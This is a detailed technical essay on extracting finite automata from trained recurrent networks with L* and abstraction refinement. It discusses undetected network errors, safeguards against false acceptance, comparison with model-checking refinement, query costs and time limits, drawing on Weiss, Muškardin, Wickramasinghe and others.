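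K-means did badly on both networks trained on balanced parentheses. Weiss and colleagues let it use up to 100 clusters, and its best DFAs approximately recognized balanced parentheses to depth 3 but also accepted some unbalanced words.

### Errors behind a perfect score

The GRU wrongly accepted the unbalanced word that ended its orderly sequence, despite its perfect score on 44,697 training words. The hypothesis correctly rejected the word. The next DFA was larger and no longer described balanced parentheses to any depth. The sampler never found an unbalanced word that the GRU accepted.

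Weiss and colleagues found similar errors in an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses: a name, an @, a domain name, and an ending such as .com, .net or .co followed by a dot and two letters. The alphabet had 38 symbols. The network classified all 40,000 training words and all 2,000 test words correctly. The teacher started with two example words, the address 0@m.com and the empty word, and refinement then found seven more counterexamples:

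| Counterexample | Seconds | Network | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| @@y.net | 2.9 | reject | reject |
| 25.net | 1.6 | accept | reject |
| 5x.nem | 2.3 | accept | reject |
| 0ch.nom | 8.0 | reject | reject |
| 9s.not | 3.3 | reject | reject |
| 2hs.net | 3.6 | accept | reject |
| @cp.net | 4.4 | reject | reject |

In four of the seven cases only the hypothesis was wrong. The other three, 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, are errors by the network, which accepted "addresses" without an @. (The definition printed in the paper requires an address to start with a letter, which would rule out 0@m.com too. The three errors are errors under either rule.)

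All seven words end in a dot and three letters, like the address the teacher supplied. This fits how the check works, since it takes its separating suffixes from the hypothesis, which L* had built around 0@m.com. A uniform sampler doesn't use the hypothesis to choose words, and only about 1 random word in two million ends in .net. In 400 seconds, the sampler found no counterexample beyond the supplied one. K-means, with up to 100 clusters, returned a DFA that rejects every word.

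A perfect test score is consistent with these findings. Zero errors on 2,000 test words gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.15%, but only for words drawn the same way as the test set. Weiss and colleagues made their invalid addresses from random strings and from valid addresses with up to nine changes. Short strings like 25.net would be rare among these, so the network could misclassify many such strings and still get a perfect score.

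Refinement was much better at exposing the email network's errors than at describing what the network had learned. The last hypothesis before time ran out had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training words.

Weiss and colleagues write that networks with perfect scores but simple errors were "annoyingly frequent", but they don't say how frequent. They published four cases: one of the two parentheses networks (the GRU), the only email network, and two more in the conference version. One of the last two, a GRU trained on unnested lists in a simplified JSON format, also had perfect scores but accepted the unclosed list `[0,F`.

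The other is an LSTM trained to accept words containing the digits 1 to 5 in ascending order, each at least once, with letters scattered among them. It also classified all of its 20,000 training words and 2,000 test words correctly. After 9.5 seconds and two counterexamples, L* proposed exactly the DFA for the intended language. A teacher that compared this DFA with the training data would have accepted it, because it agreed with the network on every training word. The parallel exploration refined the partition for another 85 seconds before finding that the network accepts aca11, whose only digit is 1. When the 400 seconds were up, the hypothesis had 118 states and also agreed with the network on all the training words.

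## Wrong hypotheses accepted because the partition is too coarse

The parallel exploration can also stop too early, accepting a wrong hypothesis after following only a handful of words.

Extraction starts with one cell, and L* starts with membership queries on the empty word and the one-symbol words. If the network gives all these words the same class, the first hypothesis has a single state. The exploration then runs the network from h₀ on each symbol, which leads only to hidden states in the same cell, and compares the class of each with the hypothesis. L* has already queried these words, so the comparison can't reveal an error. The check accepts a DFA that gives every word the same class, regardless of how the network classifies longer words.

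A wrong hypothesis with two states can be accepted almost as easily as one with a single state. Suppose L* has given the symbol a its own state. With s symbols, its table then holds the answers for 2s + 1 words: the empty word, the single symbols, and a followed by each symbol. An exploration of two cells also follows at most 2s + 1 words, and these are the same words if it first enters the second cell on a. There is then no conflict of either kind as long as the boundary separates the accepted words from the rejected ones. Weiss and colleagues describe this as a stage at which the hypothesis and the abstraction both reflect only very short words and have not yet diverged. The rotation example with one cut was such a case.

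### Extra test words

Weiss and colleagues take two precautions. The first is to test a few words that don't come from the exploration. If the user can supply a word that the network accepts and one that it rejects, the teacher tests both at the start of every equivalence query. A one-state hypothesis must be wrong about one of them. Without the address 0@m.com, the teacher for the email network could have accepted a DFA that rejects everything.

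If no such pair is available, the teacher draws 100 random words whenever it is about to accept. For the Tomita grammars and the random languages, it picks each word's length uniformly from 0 to 10, then picks each symbol uniformly. On average, about 18 of the 100 words are at most one symbol long, so L* already has the answers for them.

Random words supplied the first counterexample for Tomita grammars 3, 4 and 7, the only Tomita languages that contain the empty word, 0 and 1. For these three, L* begins with a one-state hypothesis, which the exploration cannot refute. For the other four grammars, L* begins with two states.

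### The first split

A finer partition can't replace the extra words, because the check never gets as far as refining. It splits a cell only after a partition conflict, which takes two different hypothesis states. The second precaution therefore helps only once the hypothesis has at least two states. It makes the first split much more aggressive than the later ones:

1. Compute the mean of H, the hidden states that reached the cell before h.
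2. For each coordinate, measure the gap between h and this mean, and pick the d coordinates with the largest gaps.
3. Cut the whole space at the middle of each of these d gaps.

This gives up to 2^d cells. Weiss and colleagues found d = 10 generally sufficient, and they suggest raising it if an extraction seems to have ended too soon. The resulting partition resembles Omlin and Giles's grid with two intervals per coordinate, but it splits only d coordinates and places each cut between values the network has produced.

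In the rotation example, h is (−0.5, 0.87) and H contains only (1, 0), so the gaps in the two coordinates are 1.5 and 0.87. With d = 1, the procedure cuts only the first coordinate, at 0.25. With d = 2, it also cuts the second, at 0.43. These are the two partitions compared earlier, so the procedure accepts the wrong hypothesis with d = 1 and finds the counterexample aaa with d = 2.

The first split is based on very little evidence. While there is only one cell, a partition conflict arises as soon as some symbol takes the hypothesis out of its start state. If no symbol does, the hypothesis has only that state. So h is always the hidden state after a single symbol, and H contains h₀ and perhaps the hidden states after some other single symbols. For a GRU with two layers of 500 units, the procedure picks ten of 1,000 coordinates by how far one symbol moved them. It may miss a coordinate that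 matters only later in a word, such as one that responds to the third open parenthesis.

Later splits add few cells. Weiss and colleagues also extracted automata from 40 imperfectly trained networks, and the final partitions averaged between 1,029 and 1,035 cells. If the first split produced its full 1,024 cells, conflicts added only about five to eleven more. The first split therefore largely determines how much of the network the exploration covers. But increasing d soon requires much more computation, since each extra coordinate can double the number of cells. With the 38 symbols of the email language, exploring 1,024 cells takes up to 38,912 steps of the network, and d = 20 would allow about a million cells.

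### Removing both safeguards

To test whether the precautions are necessary, Weiss and colleagues repeated the extractions from the 180 networks, this time with d = 1 and no random words. The table gives the averages, with agreement measured on words of 100 symbols.

| States, symbols | Hidden size | LSTM: counterexamples | LSTM: states found | LSTM: agreement | GRU: counterexamples | GRU: states found | GRU: agreement |
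|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3 | 50 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 63% | 0.1 | 2.1 | 63% |
| 5, 3 | 100 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 63% | 0.0 | 2.0 | 66% |
| 5, 3 | 500 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 63% | 0.0 | 2.0 | 66% |
| 5, 5 | 50 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 74% | 0.0 | 1.8 | 74% |
| 5, 5 | 100 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 74% | 0.0 | 1.8 | 74% |
| 5, 5 | 500 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 74% | 0.0 | 1.8 | 74% |
| 10, 3 | 50 | 1.6 | 15.8 | 65% | 0.0 | 1.7 | 54% |
| 10, 3 | 100 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 57% | 0.0 | 1.7 | 54% |
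| 10, 3 | 500 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 54% | 0.3 | 2.5 | 59% |

The 180 extractions used 550 counterexamples in total with the safeguards and only 27 without them. Without them, the teacher accepted the first hypothesis for every network in 11 of the 18 groups. L*'s table starts with only the empty suffix, so a first hypothesis has at most two states, which explains the tiny DFAs. Sixteen of the 27 counterexamples came from the 50-unit LSTMs trained on ten-state languages. Extraction from that group took 9.5 seconds on average, compared with less than 0.7 in every other group, so perhaps three of its ten extractions got past the early hypotheses and ran to the 30-second limit.

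The experiment shows that the method needs some safeguard, but not which one, because Weiss and colleagues removed the split and the random words together. Running the extraction with each alone would have separated their effects.

A hypothesis that agrees with the network on 75% of random words has about a 3 in 10 trillion chance of agreeing on 100 of them in a row. Short words may be easier to get right, but the random words alone would probably have refuted most of the DFAs in the table. The split can also find counterexamples without random words, at least for balanced parentheses. The teacher drew no random words there, and the two words supplied instead, the empty word and ), were among L*'s first membership queries anyway. The partition still produced counterexamples with up to nine nested pairs.

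### What 100 agreeing words show

A hypothesis that is wrong on 2.95% of the words the sampler draws has a 5% chance of passing 100 independent tests. Passing all 100 therefore gives 95% confidence that the error rate on such words is below about 3%.

Even this is slightly generous, because a teacher that tests several hypotheses gives wrong ones several chances to slip through. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, gives the usual correction, which is to draw more words at each query. For the t-th query the number is

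mₜ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + t ln 2).

A hypothesis with an error rate above ε then passes the t-th query with probability at most δ/2ᵗ, and these probabilities sum to at most δ over all queries. With δ = 0.05 and 100 words per query, the formula bounds the error rate at 3.7% for the first query and 6.5% for the fifth.

The bound applies only to words drawn the same way as the sample. Each length from 0 to 10 makes up one eleventh of the sample, so a hypothesis could be right about every word of up to nine symbols, wrong about a third of those with ten, and still have an error rate of only 3%. Errors on longer words aren't counted.

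A variant of the rotating network defeats both safeguards. Each a turns the hidden state by an eleventh of a circle, and the network accepts if the first coordinate exceeds 0.95, so it accepts exactly the words whose length is divisible by 11. As before, the first hypothesis accepts only the empty word. The first split separates (1, 0) from (0.84, 0.54) by cutting the first coordinate at 0.92 and the second at 0.27. The hidden states after a and aa both lie in the upper left cell, and the hypothesis rejects both words, so the exploration ends without a conflict. The random words have at most ten symbols, and the hypothesis classifies all of them correctly. The teacher therefore accepts the hypothesis, although it rejects every non-empty word that the network accepts.

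### What acceptance proves in model checking

Starting with a coarse abstraction and refining it as needed is an established technique in model checking, which verifies hardware and software designs by searching their possible states. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes a version in which accepting a design proves that it has the property being checked.

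The difference lies in the transitions. Their abstraction has a transition from one cell to another if at least one state in the first cell can move to at least one state in the second. Every run of the real system then has a counterpart in the abstraction, which may also contain runs that the system can't perform. If a property of all runs holds in the abstraction, it holds in the system too. (The basic statements in the property must not distinguish between states in the same cell.)

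Clarke and colleagues use the example of a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. The property to prove is that the light always eventually turns red again. Suppose the abstraction merges green and yellow into one cell, "go". Green moves to yellow, so "go" has a transition to itself. Yellow moves to red, so "go" also has a transition to red. The abstraction can violate the property by staying in "go" forever, but the real light can't. Clarke and colleagues call such a counterexample spurious. Their procedure finds the first step in a spurious run that the system can't take, splits the cell just before that step, and tries again.

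This traffic light is the rotating network in another form. Red corresponds to the accepting hidden state (1, 0), green to the state after a, and yellow to the state after aa. Merging green and yellow into "go" gives the partition with one cut. But Weiss and colleagues take a cell's transitions only from the first hidden state that entered it, which here is green. Green moves to yellow, so the only transition from "go" leads back to "go", and the step from yellow to red is lost. In the abstraction, the light therefore never returns to red after leaving it, which matches the wrong hypothesis that only the empty word is accepted.

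The abstraction of Clarke and colleagues would have prevented this acceptance. It contains the run red, "go", red, which conflicts with the hypothesis. This run is spurious because green doesn't move to red, so the procedure would split "go" into green and yellow. It would then find the run red, green, yellow, red, which is real and corresponds to aaa.

Both methods test a suspected counterexample on the real system before reporting it, so neither reports a false one. They differ in what it means to find no counterexample. For properties whose counterexamples are paths or loops, Clarke and colleagues prove that their method always ends with either a real counterexample or a proof. Their method also found a subtle error, after three refinements, in a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches that their existing model checker couldn't handle.

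The guarantee depends on the program having finitely many states and on an algorithm that can compute the transitions for a whole cell at once. For a network, the algorithm would have to determine whether any of the infinitely many hidden states in one cell moves into another, and either cell may have a curved SVM boundary. For some classes of network, no such guarantee is possible because equivalence is undecidable.

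### Covering more than one hidden state per cell

Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, go part of the way towards an abstraction that covers all behaviour. Their networks read vectors of real numbers, so the alphabet is infinite. They arrange recorded runs of a network in a tree, where each state stores a box (one interval per coordinate) containing all the hidden states recorded there. They then merge states of the same class if the centres of their boxes point in similar directions, and give the merged state a box that covers both.

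The finished automaton is guaranteed to accept every recorded word that the network accepted. Slimi and colleagues note that it may also accept words that the network rejects and, if there were too few recordings, reject words that the network accepts. They found neither error for networks trained on the seven Tomita grammars or on seven versions of them with numerical inputs, but these languages are easy, and the automata had at most four states. L* already guarantees more, since its hypothesis agrees with all the recorded answers, including the rejections.

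Slimi and colleagues also test directly whether a partition is too coarse, although their partition divides the inputs rather than the hidden states. If two recorded runs pass through the same input cells at every step but end in different classes, the partition can't represent the network faithfully, and a finer one is needed. This test too can only find problems that occur in the recordings.

A proof would need boxes that also cover hidden states nobody has recorded. Interval arithmetic can provide them for a simple network. Suppose a network has one hidden coordinate, h, that starts at 0. Reading a changes h to 0.2h + 0.8, reading b changes it to 0.2h, and the network accepts if h is above 0.5. If h is between 0 and 1, reading a gives a value between 0.8 and 1, and reading b gives a value between 0 and 0.2. With a cut at 0.5, each cell has a single class, and each symbol takes all the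 hidden states in a cell to the same cell. These two conditions guarantee a correct abstraction, so two interval calculations prove that the network accepts exactly the words ending in a.

The same technique works badly on the rotating network. The smallest upright box around a square turned by 120 degrees is 1.37 times as wide as the square, so after eight steps a small box has grown to 12 times its original width, even though rotation preserves distances. The box soon crosses cell boundaries that the actual hidden states never reach, and the comparison produces spurious conflicts. Over-approximation therefore replaces false acceptances with false alarms, and it is useful only when the boxes stay small enough to limit those alarms.

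### Accepted automata that later tests refuted

False acceptance also occurs with well-trained networks and with the original code. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues compared refinement to random sampling and to their own guided tests, and Muškardin's thesis reports the results. Each guided test starts with a word that leads to a chosen state of the hypothesis, continues with random symbols, and ends with a suffix that distinguishes some of the hypothesis's states.

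The networks had two layers of 50 units and classified all their training and validation words correctly. Each extraction had a time limit of 500 seconds. The table compares the size of each extracted DFA with that of the minimal DFA for its language.

| Tomita grammar | States needed for the language | Refinement | Random sampling | Guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
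| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

Since L* adds states only when the network's answers require them, no DFA with fewer than 46 states can match the network for the first grammar, and refinement's two-state DFA is wrong about some words. The same argument applies to every grammar except the fourth. (The two states for the seventh may be a misprint. L* starts with one accepting state there, and a single rejected word should already take it to at least three.)

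Muškardin concludes that the largest models are the most accurate. The sizes prove that the smaller models are wrong, but a larger model does not necessarily agree with the network on more words. For example, the 134-state DFA extracted from the email network was inaccurate despite its size. The thesis compares the Tomita extractions by size and number of counterexamples, but does not measure their agreement with the network on a common set of test words. It reports one representative run for each experiment.

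These false acceptances are milder than those in the extractions without safeguards. For most grammars, refinement returned the DFA of the language the network was meant to learn and missed only the network's deviations from that language. That DFA may be good enough as a summary of the network, but it doesn't help someone looking for errors, because it makes the network appear to have none.

Such departures can be rare, as they were for the third grammar. Guided testing refuted the first two hypotheses after four and five tests, but it needed 1,428 to refute the correct five-state DFA. Random sampling needed 33,929. If errors are that rare among random words, a sample of 100 words has only a 0.3% chance of including one. After finding the first error, guided testing refuted most later hypotheses in fewer than 20 tests each. Muškardin's explanation is that the enlarged hypothesis contains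 more of the network's structure, so tests that start from its states reach new errors sooner.

On balanced parentheses, refinement found the counterexamples )) and (()) in half a second, then accepted a hypothesis that was still wrong about the intended language. Guided testing refuted that hypothesis after 4.6 seconds with ((ik()fa)), which has three levels of nesting. A version that favours symbols which change the hypothesis's state, as parentheses do and letters usually don't, took between 0.01 and 0.03 seconds per counterexample. Sample output on the project's code page, *Extracting FSM From RNNs*, lists nine counterexamples to an accepted model, each found within 0.14 seconds.

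Refinement had reached depth 8 on the parentheses networks of Weiss and colleagues. Muškardin used the same code but different networks, and doesn't give the value of d, so it's unclear why the results differ. But success on one parentheses network doesn't guarantee success on another.

Random sampling did no better on Muškardin's parentheses network, although it tested far more than 100 words. It also accepted a wrong hypothesis after two counterexamples. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the formula required this third hypothesis to pass 6,685 random tests. Guided testing then found errors after 166 tests on average. Both results can hold because the 0.1% bound applies only to uniformly random words of 4 to 20 symbols, few of which are balanced and deeply nested. Muškardin warns that such bounds can create a false sense of security when the sampled words don't resemble those the network will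 process in use.

An automaton can pass a very large test and still have errors that are easy to find. In *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) describe their winning entry in a competition to extract simple models from trained networks. For one network, an 18-state DFA had an error rate of 0.0002% on the organisers' hidden test set, or one word in 500,000. Stronger testing still found many counterexamples, and the hypothesis grew substantially. Muškardin and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a regular language imperfectly. They still submitted a small model, which suited the competition because it also scored simplicity.

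Guided tests could replace the 100 random words in the refinement method, since both need only the network's outputs. They would make false acceptance rarer but can't rule it out. Each error they uncover can also add hundreds of states to the hypothesis.

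## Query cost, stalled refinement and time limits

Extraction slows as the hypothesis grows, but L* spends nearly all the extra time on its observation table. The search for counterexamples stays fast because the number of cells in the partition limits how long one exploration can take.

### The cost of one exploration

With m reached cells and s symbols, one exploration takes at most m × s network steps, each followed by a look-up in the tree of splits. If the first split cut ten coordinates, each look-up takes ten threshold comparisons, plus one SVM evaluation for each later split on the same branch.

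With 1,024 cells and 10 symbols, the exploration takes at most 10,240 steps. Enumerating all words, shortest first, would reach that limit before finishing the four-symbol words, even if it reused the hidden state of every prefix. The exploration could follow a word of up to 1,024 symbols if each symbol but the last led to a new cell. The number of steps doesn't depend on the number of hidden coordinates, although each step takes more computation in a larger network.

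Many explorations stop well short of the limit because a counterexample ends the query at once. Only a query that ends in acceptance has to process every reachable cell. Keeping the partition between queries also saves steps, as does continuing the exploration after a split where possible.

Splits that do force a restart increase the number of steps. Ten restarts with 1,024 cells and 10 symbols could bring the total to about 113,000. Each conflict also adds steps, because the check has to test the separating suffix on every word that reached the cell earlier. With 200 such words and a five-symbol suffix, that takes 1,000 steps if the implementation continues from the stored hidden states, and more if it runs every word from the beginning, as the printed pseudocode does.

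The computation needed for an exploration grows only linearly with the number of cells, and each split after the first adds just one cell.

### The cost of updating the table

L*'s table grows faster. A hypothesis with n states needs at least n main prefixes, and each of these needs an extended prefix for each of the s symbols, so the table has at least n × s + 1 rows. Each column adds one bit to a row, so telling n rows apart takes at least log₂ n columns and can take about n.

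For 810 states and 10 symbols, the table has at least 8,101 rows and between 10 and about 810 columns, or roughly 81,000 to 6.6 million entries. Entries that share a word need only one query between them. However, each query runs the network on a whole word, whereas the exploration counts single steps. Counterexamples enlarge the table further, because some of their prefixes add rows for states it already covers.

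More economical learners exist. Weiss and colleagues suggest replacing L* with one such as TTT, whose successors, according to *Learnlib 10 Years Later* (2025), store prefixes and suffixes without redundancy. But there is a limit to what any replacement can save. Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager, in *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*, report that the most efficient known algorithms need on the order of kn² + n log m membership queries, where k is the number of symbols and m the length of the longest counterexample. They also prove that for every learning algorithm there are automata on which

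M + (⌈n/2⌉ − 1)E ≥ (k − 1)⌊n/2⌋(⌈n/2⌉ − 1),

where M is the number of membership queries and E the number of wrong hypotheses. (They prove this for machines that produce an output at each transition, and note that it is straightforward to adapt such a bound to DFAs.)

The proof uses a family of automata in which (k − 1)⌊n/2⌋ transitions could each lead to any of ⌈n/2⌉ states. In the worst case, the learner has to rule out all the wrong targets of a transition one by one or use an equivalence query on it. With 810 states and 10 symbols, the right-hand side is about 1.47 million, and each wrong hypothesis reduces the required number of membership queries by only 404. A better learner can need far fewer queries on a particular network, but in the worst case the number still grows with the square of the number of states.

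### Twenty times as much time

Weiss and colleagues measured the effect of the time limit on networks that had learned their languages badly. They generated ten random DFAs with 10 states and 10 symbols and trained four two-layer networks on each: an LSTM and a GRU with 50 units, and an LSTM and a GRU with 100. Average test accuracy was between 74% and 79%. (The text of the paper puts it below "0.8%", a slip for 80%.)

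They extracted a DFA from each of the 40 networks under five time limits, starting over for each limit. None of the extractions reached equivalence within its time limit, so the result of each was its latest hypothesis. The table gives the average size of these hypotheses and their agreement with the networks on the training words.

| Limit in seconds | LSTM, 50 units: states | LSTM, 50 units: agreement | LSTM, 100 units: states | LSTM, 100 units: agreement | GRU, 50 units: states | GRU, 50 units: agreement | GRU, 100 units: states | GRU, 100 units: agreement |
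|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 116 | 85% | 113 | 77% | 132 | 86% | 141 | 77% |
| 100 | 178 | 87% | 200 | 79% | 210 | 86% | 174 | 78% |
| 200 | 300 | 87% | 313 | 81% | 352 | 87% | 306 | 79% |
| 500 | 466 | 88% | 532 | 81% | 540 | 89% | 567 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 810 | 90% | 728 | 83% | 830 | 90% | 780 | 82% |

With 20 times as much time, the hypotheses became roughly six to seven times as large, but agreement rose by only four to six percentage points.

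The partition hardly changed between the 50-second and 1,000-second runs. If the first split produced its full 1,024 cells, later splits added an average of five to seven cells in the 50-second runs and eight to ten in the 1,000-second runs. The number of counterexamples per extraction increased almost as slowly, from 5.0–6.3 to 7.5–9.7. The runs therefore made about one later split per counterexample, with no sign that the check was repeatedly splitting cells without result.

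Equivalence queries took less than 1.5 seconds on average across all the experiments. At that rate, the roughly ten queries in a 1,000-second extraction would take about 15 seconds in total. Updating the table took far longer. Every 50-second extraction had at least one update that took more than 10 seconds, and every 1,000-second extraction had at least one that took more than 314 seconds.

L* clearly used up the time, but a faster L* might not improve the result much. Each time the hypothesis doubled in size, agreement rose by about two percentage points. At that rate, going from 90% to 99% would take a DFA of roughly 18,000 states, which is too large to be a readable summary of a network trained on a ten-state language. Weiss and colleagues mention that some networks lead to DFAs of more than 30,000 states.

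The extracted hypotheses can also be compared with the original ten-state DFAs. A network's test accuracy is the share of test words on which it agrees with the DFA of its intended language. For the 100-unit networks, this was 78% for the LSTMs and 79% for the GRUs. The hypotheses extracted from the same networks in 50 seconds had more than 100 states and agreed with them on 77% of the training words. The comparison is rough because the two sets of words differ, but it suggests that the first hundred states brought no improvement over the ten-state DFA. L* has to account for every answer the network gives and can't discard any as noise.

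### Why the last hypothesis is the result

When time runs out, there are two automata to choose from: the latest hypothesis and the current abstraction. Weiss and colleagues compared both with the networks. These are the averages after 50 seconds, again on the training words, with the abstractions minimised:

| Network | Hypothesis: states | Hypothesis: agreement | Abstraction: states | Abstraction: agreement |
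|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 units | 116 | 85% | 157 | 66% |
| LSTM, 100 units | 113 | 77% | 304 | 62% |
| GRU, 50 units | 132 | 86% | 349 | 70% |
| GRU, 100 units | 141 | 77% | 508 | 62% |

The abstraction had more states than the hypotheses in all four groups but agreed with the network less often, so its lower accuracy doesn't come from having too few states. More time made no difference. After 1,000 seconds, the abstraction's agreement with the network was still between 62% and 70%, while the hypotheses had reached 82% to 90%.

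This settles which automaton the procedure should return, but it isn't a fair comparison of partitions and L*. As Weiss and colleagues acknowledge, the check handles counterexamples before splits, so it improves the abstraction only when it can't improve the hypothesis. Only a tiny share of the running time was also spent on refining the abstraction. A procedure that spent most of its 1,000 seconds splitting cells might produce a better abstraction, but they didn't test this.

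Returning the last hypothesis when time runs out doesn't guarantee a useful result. For the email network, L* proposed a 134-state DFA after 178 seconds. The teacher refuted it in 4.4 seconds with the counterexample @cp.net, and L* ran for the remaining 217 seconds or so without finishing its next update. The extraction therefore returned the 134-state DFA, whose accuracy was near chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent what this network had learned.

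Finding the seven counterexamples for the email network took 26 of the 400 seconds. The 38-symbol alphabet makes updates particularly slow, because each new main prefix adds 38 extended prefixes. A counterexample of seven symbols can add more than 250 rows even before L* discovers any new states.

### Splits that bring no counterexample

An extraction can also stall when the equivalence check keeps splitting cells of the partition while the hypothesis stays the same. These splits may be needed to confirm a correct hypothesis, or they may come before a counterexample to a wrong one, and the sequence of splits doesn't show which. For example, until the check found the counterexample aca11, the extraction from the LSTM trained on ascending digits looked the same as one that was about to end with the right answer.

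Imperfect splits can prolong stalled refinement, since each further split of the same cell may require a full restart. If an SVM leaves all the hidden states on one side, the extraction repeats the same conflict until the time limit. Wickramasinghe and colleagues accept a split only after checking that it puts the two hidden states it was meant to separate in different cells. The same test would detect a failed SVM split, which could then be replaced with a cut halfway between the new hidden state and one earlier hidden state in the cell.

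### Hypotheses that never stop growing

Irregularities in a network can make L*'s hypothesis grow sharply. Weiss and colleagues saw this in a GRU trained on words with three kinds of brackets. Up to the 24th hypothesis, which had 26 states, every update took less than 10 seconds. The next counterexample led L* to places where the GRU had overfitted its training data. That update took 68 seconds and produced a DFA with 47 states, and all later updates took between 15 and 35 seconds. Each counterexample still took less than three seconds to find.

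In the model-extraction competition, Muškardin and colleagues could find no meaningful structure for one network, and learning ran in what they call "a practically infinite loop". They stopped it at various points, but the larger models were no more accurate than the smaller ones.

A hypothesis also grows without end if the network's language isn't regular, but this growth can be orderly. Weiss and colleagues extracted DFAs from an LSTM trained on words of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Within 400 seconds, L* had reached a DFA that was correct for up to 20 of each letter. The last three completed updates took 46, 54 and 63 seconds, and another had been running for 53 seconds when time ran out. Each counterexample took less than five seconds to find.

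The minimal DFA for up to 20 a's and b's has only 42 states, so its size alone doesn't explain why an update takes a minute. The updates are probably slow because the table is redundant. If the counterexamples were ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, L* would have stored all their prefixes, a total of 231 different words, or more than five for each state. The suffixes also get longer, so each membership query takes more steps. TTT avoids this kind of waste.

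The run on balanced parentheses ended the same way. The teacher found all nine counterexamples for the LSTM in a total of 47 seconds. L* used the rest of the 400 seconds and timed out during the update that followed the ninth counterexample.

Since any network on a real computer has finitely many states, the distinction between an irregular network and one with a non-regular language is practical. The rate at which the hypothesis grows helps to tell them apart. For the a's and b's, allowing one more of each letter adds two states. For the 50-unit LSTMs trained on random DFAs, the hypotheses extracted in 1,000 seconds had used 2.3 more counterexamples than those extracted in 100 seconds and had 632 more states, or about 275 per counterexample. Orderly growth means that an early hypothesis is correct up to some depth, so stopping early loses little. A sudden jump in size suggests that L* has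 begun to record the network's mistakes, and the hypothesis just before the jump may be the more useful summary.

For one network in the competition, a much larger DFA was only slightly more accurate. Muškardin and colleagues suspected that this network's language was context-free, meaning that it may involve nesting of unlimited depth. A DFA with 200 states had an error rate of 0.12% on the organisers' hidden test set, and one with 7,708 states had a rate of 0.075%.

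### Limits on time, size and rounds

The time limit that Weiss and colleagues use suits L* poorly, because L* rarely proposes hypotheses and loses its work on any update that is unfinished when time runs out. More than half of the email extraction's 400 seconds was wasted this way.

Muškardin and colleagues instead limited the number of rounds. For three networks whose behaviour wasn't regular, they used the KV algorithm, named after Kearns and Vazirani, which needs n rounds to learn a DFA with n states. They stopped it after 200, 1,500 and 500 rounds, and the resulting DFAs had error rates of 0.007%, 0.014% and 0.007%. Because KV builds its hypothesis in small steps, it can stop at almost any size without losing much work.

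In exchange, KV needs many more equivalence queries. L* reached hypotheses of about 800 states with fewer than ten counterexamples. If KV needed 800 equivalence queries to reach the same size, at 1.5 seconds each, the queries alone would take 20 minutes, and the bottleneck would move from the learner to the teacher.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues combine several stopping rules in their variant with hyperplane splits:

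- The search ends if it makes more than 10 splits without finding a counterexample.
- It ends if the words it is testing are more than five symbols longer than the last counterexample and it has found no new one.
- It ends after 10 seconds in any case.

They argue that stopping early did no harm, because further errors are unlikely once the search has passed these thresholds without finding a counterexample. Their results are consistent with this for most of the 54 networks, which were small and had mostly learned simple languages. But the thresholds are arbitrary as general rules. A limit of ten fruitless splits might well have ended the search on the ascending-digits network before it reached aca11. The length rule fails on the rotating network that accepts words whose length is divisible by 11, because the first hypothesis is right about all words shorter than 11 symbols. If the rule counts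 from length 0 when there is no earlier counterexample, the search ends at six symbols.

The variant needs such rules more than the parallel exploration does. Running the network from the beginning on each of the 65,535 binary words of up to 15 symbols takes 917,506 steps, or about 65,500 if the implementation stores the hidden state of every prefix. The parallel exploration could cover the largest partition in the study, which had 17 cells, in 34 steps. The variant also starts again with the first word after a counterexample or a split.

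Enumeration is practical for short words over an alphabet of two or three symbols, but not for large alphabets. The email network misclassifies 25.net, which has six symbols. With an alphabet of 38, an enumeration would have to test 81 million shorter words before reaching any word of that length. The parallel exploration found 25.net in 1.6 seconds.

### The fifth symbol from the right

RL13, one of the languages in the hyperplane study, illustrates how a time limit can affect extraction. It contains the binary words whose fifth symbol from the right is 1. A DFA reads from left to right without access to the word's length, so its state has to record the last five symbols. The minimal DFA therefore has 2⁵ = 32 states, far more than any other language in the study needs.

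The LSTM that Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained on this language classified 99% of words correctly. At the 10-second limit, its extracted DFA had 28 states and agreed with the network on only 68% of words. The last change had come at 9.98 seconds, so the extraction was still in progress. Starting from k-means clusters gave a DFA with 19 states and the same 68% agreement.

The 32 states needn't have been an obstacle. Suppose a network follows the language exactly and L* uses Angluin's table:

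1. The first hypothesis has a single rejecting state, because the network rejects all words of fewer than five symbols.
2. The shortest counterexamples have five symbols, and the first in order is 10000, the 48th word in the enumeration.
3. L* adds the prefixes of 10000. Making the table consistent then adds the suffixes 0, 00, 000 and 0000.
4. Together with the empty suffix, these reveal the last five symbols of any prefix. For example, appending 0000 moves the last symbol to the fifth place from the right.
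5. Closing the table produces all 32 states, with 65 rows and five columns.

One counterexample and at most 325 membership queries are therefore enough. Wickramasinghe and colleagues add only one prefix and one suffix per counterexample, so their learner may need the string 10000 four times, which is still little work.

The published results don't show why the extraction got stuck. The LSTM's mistakes may be the cause. An accuracy of 99% still leaves several hundred of the 65,535 words misclassified, and a single wrong answer in such a small table can create a false state or merge two that should be separate. The last hypothesis was a poor choice, because the 32-state DFA of the intended language would have agreed with the LSTM on 99% of words.

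The GRU had learned the language less well, with an accuracy of 88%. Its extracted DFA had 45 states, 13 more than the language needs, and agreed with the network on 90% of words. The language's own 32-state DFA would have agreed on 88%, so the extra states raised agreement by two percentage points.

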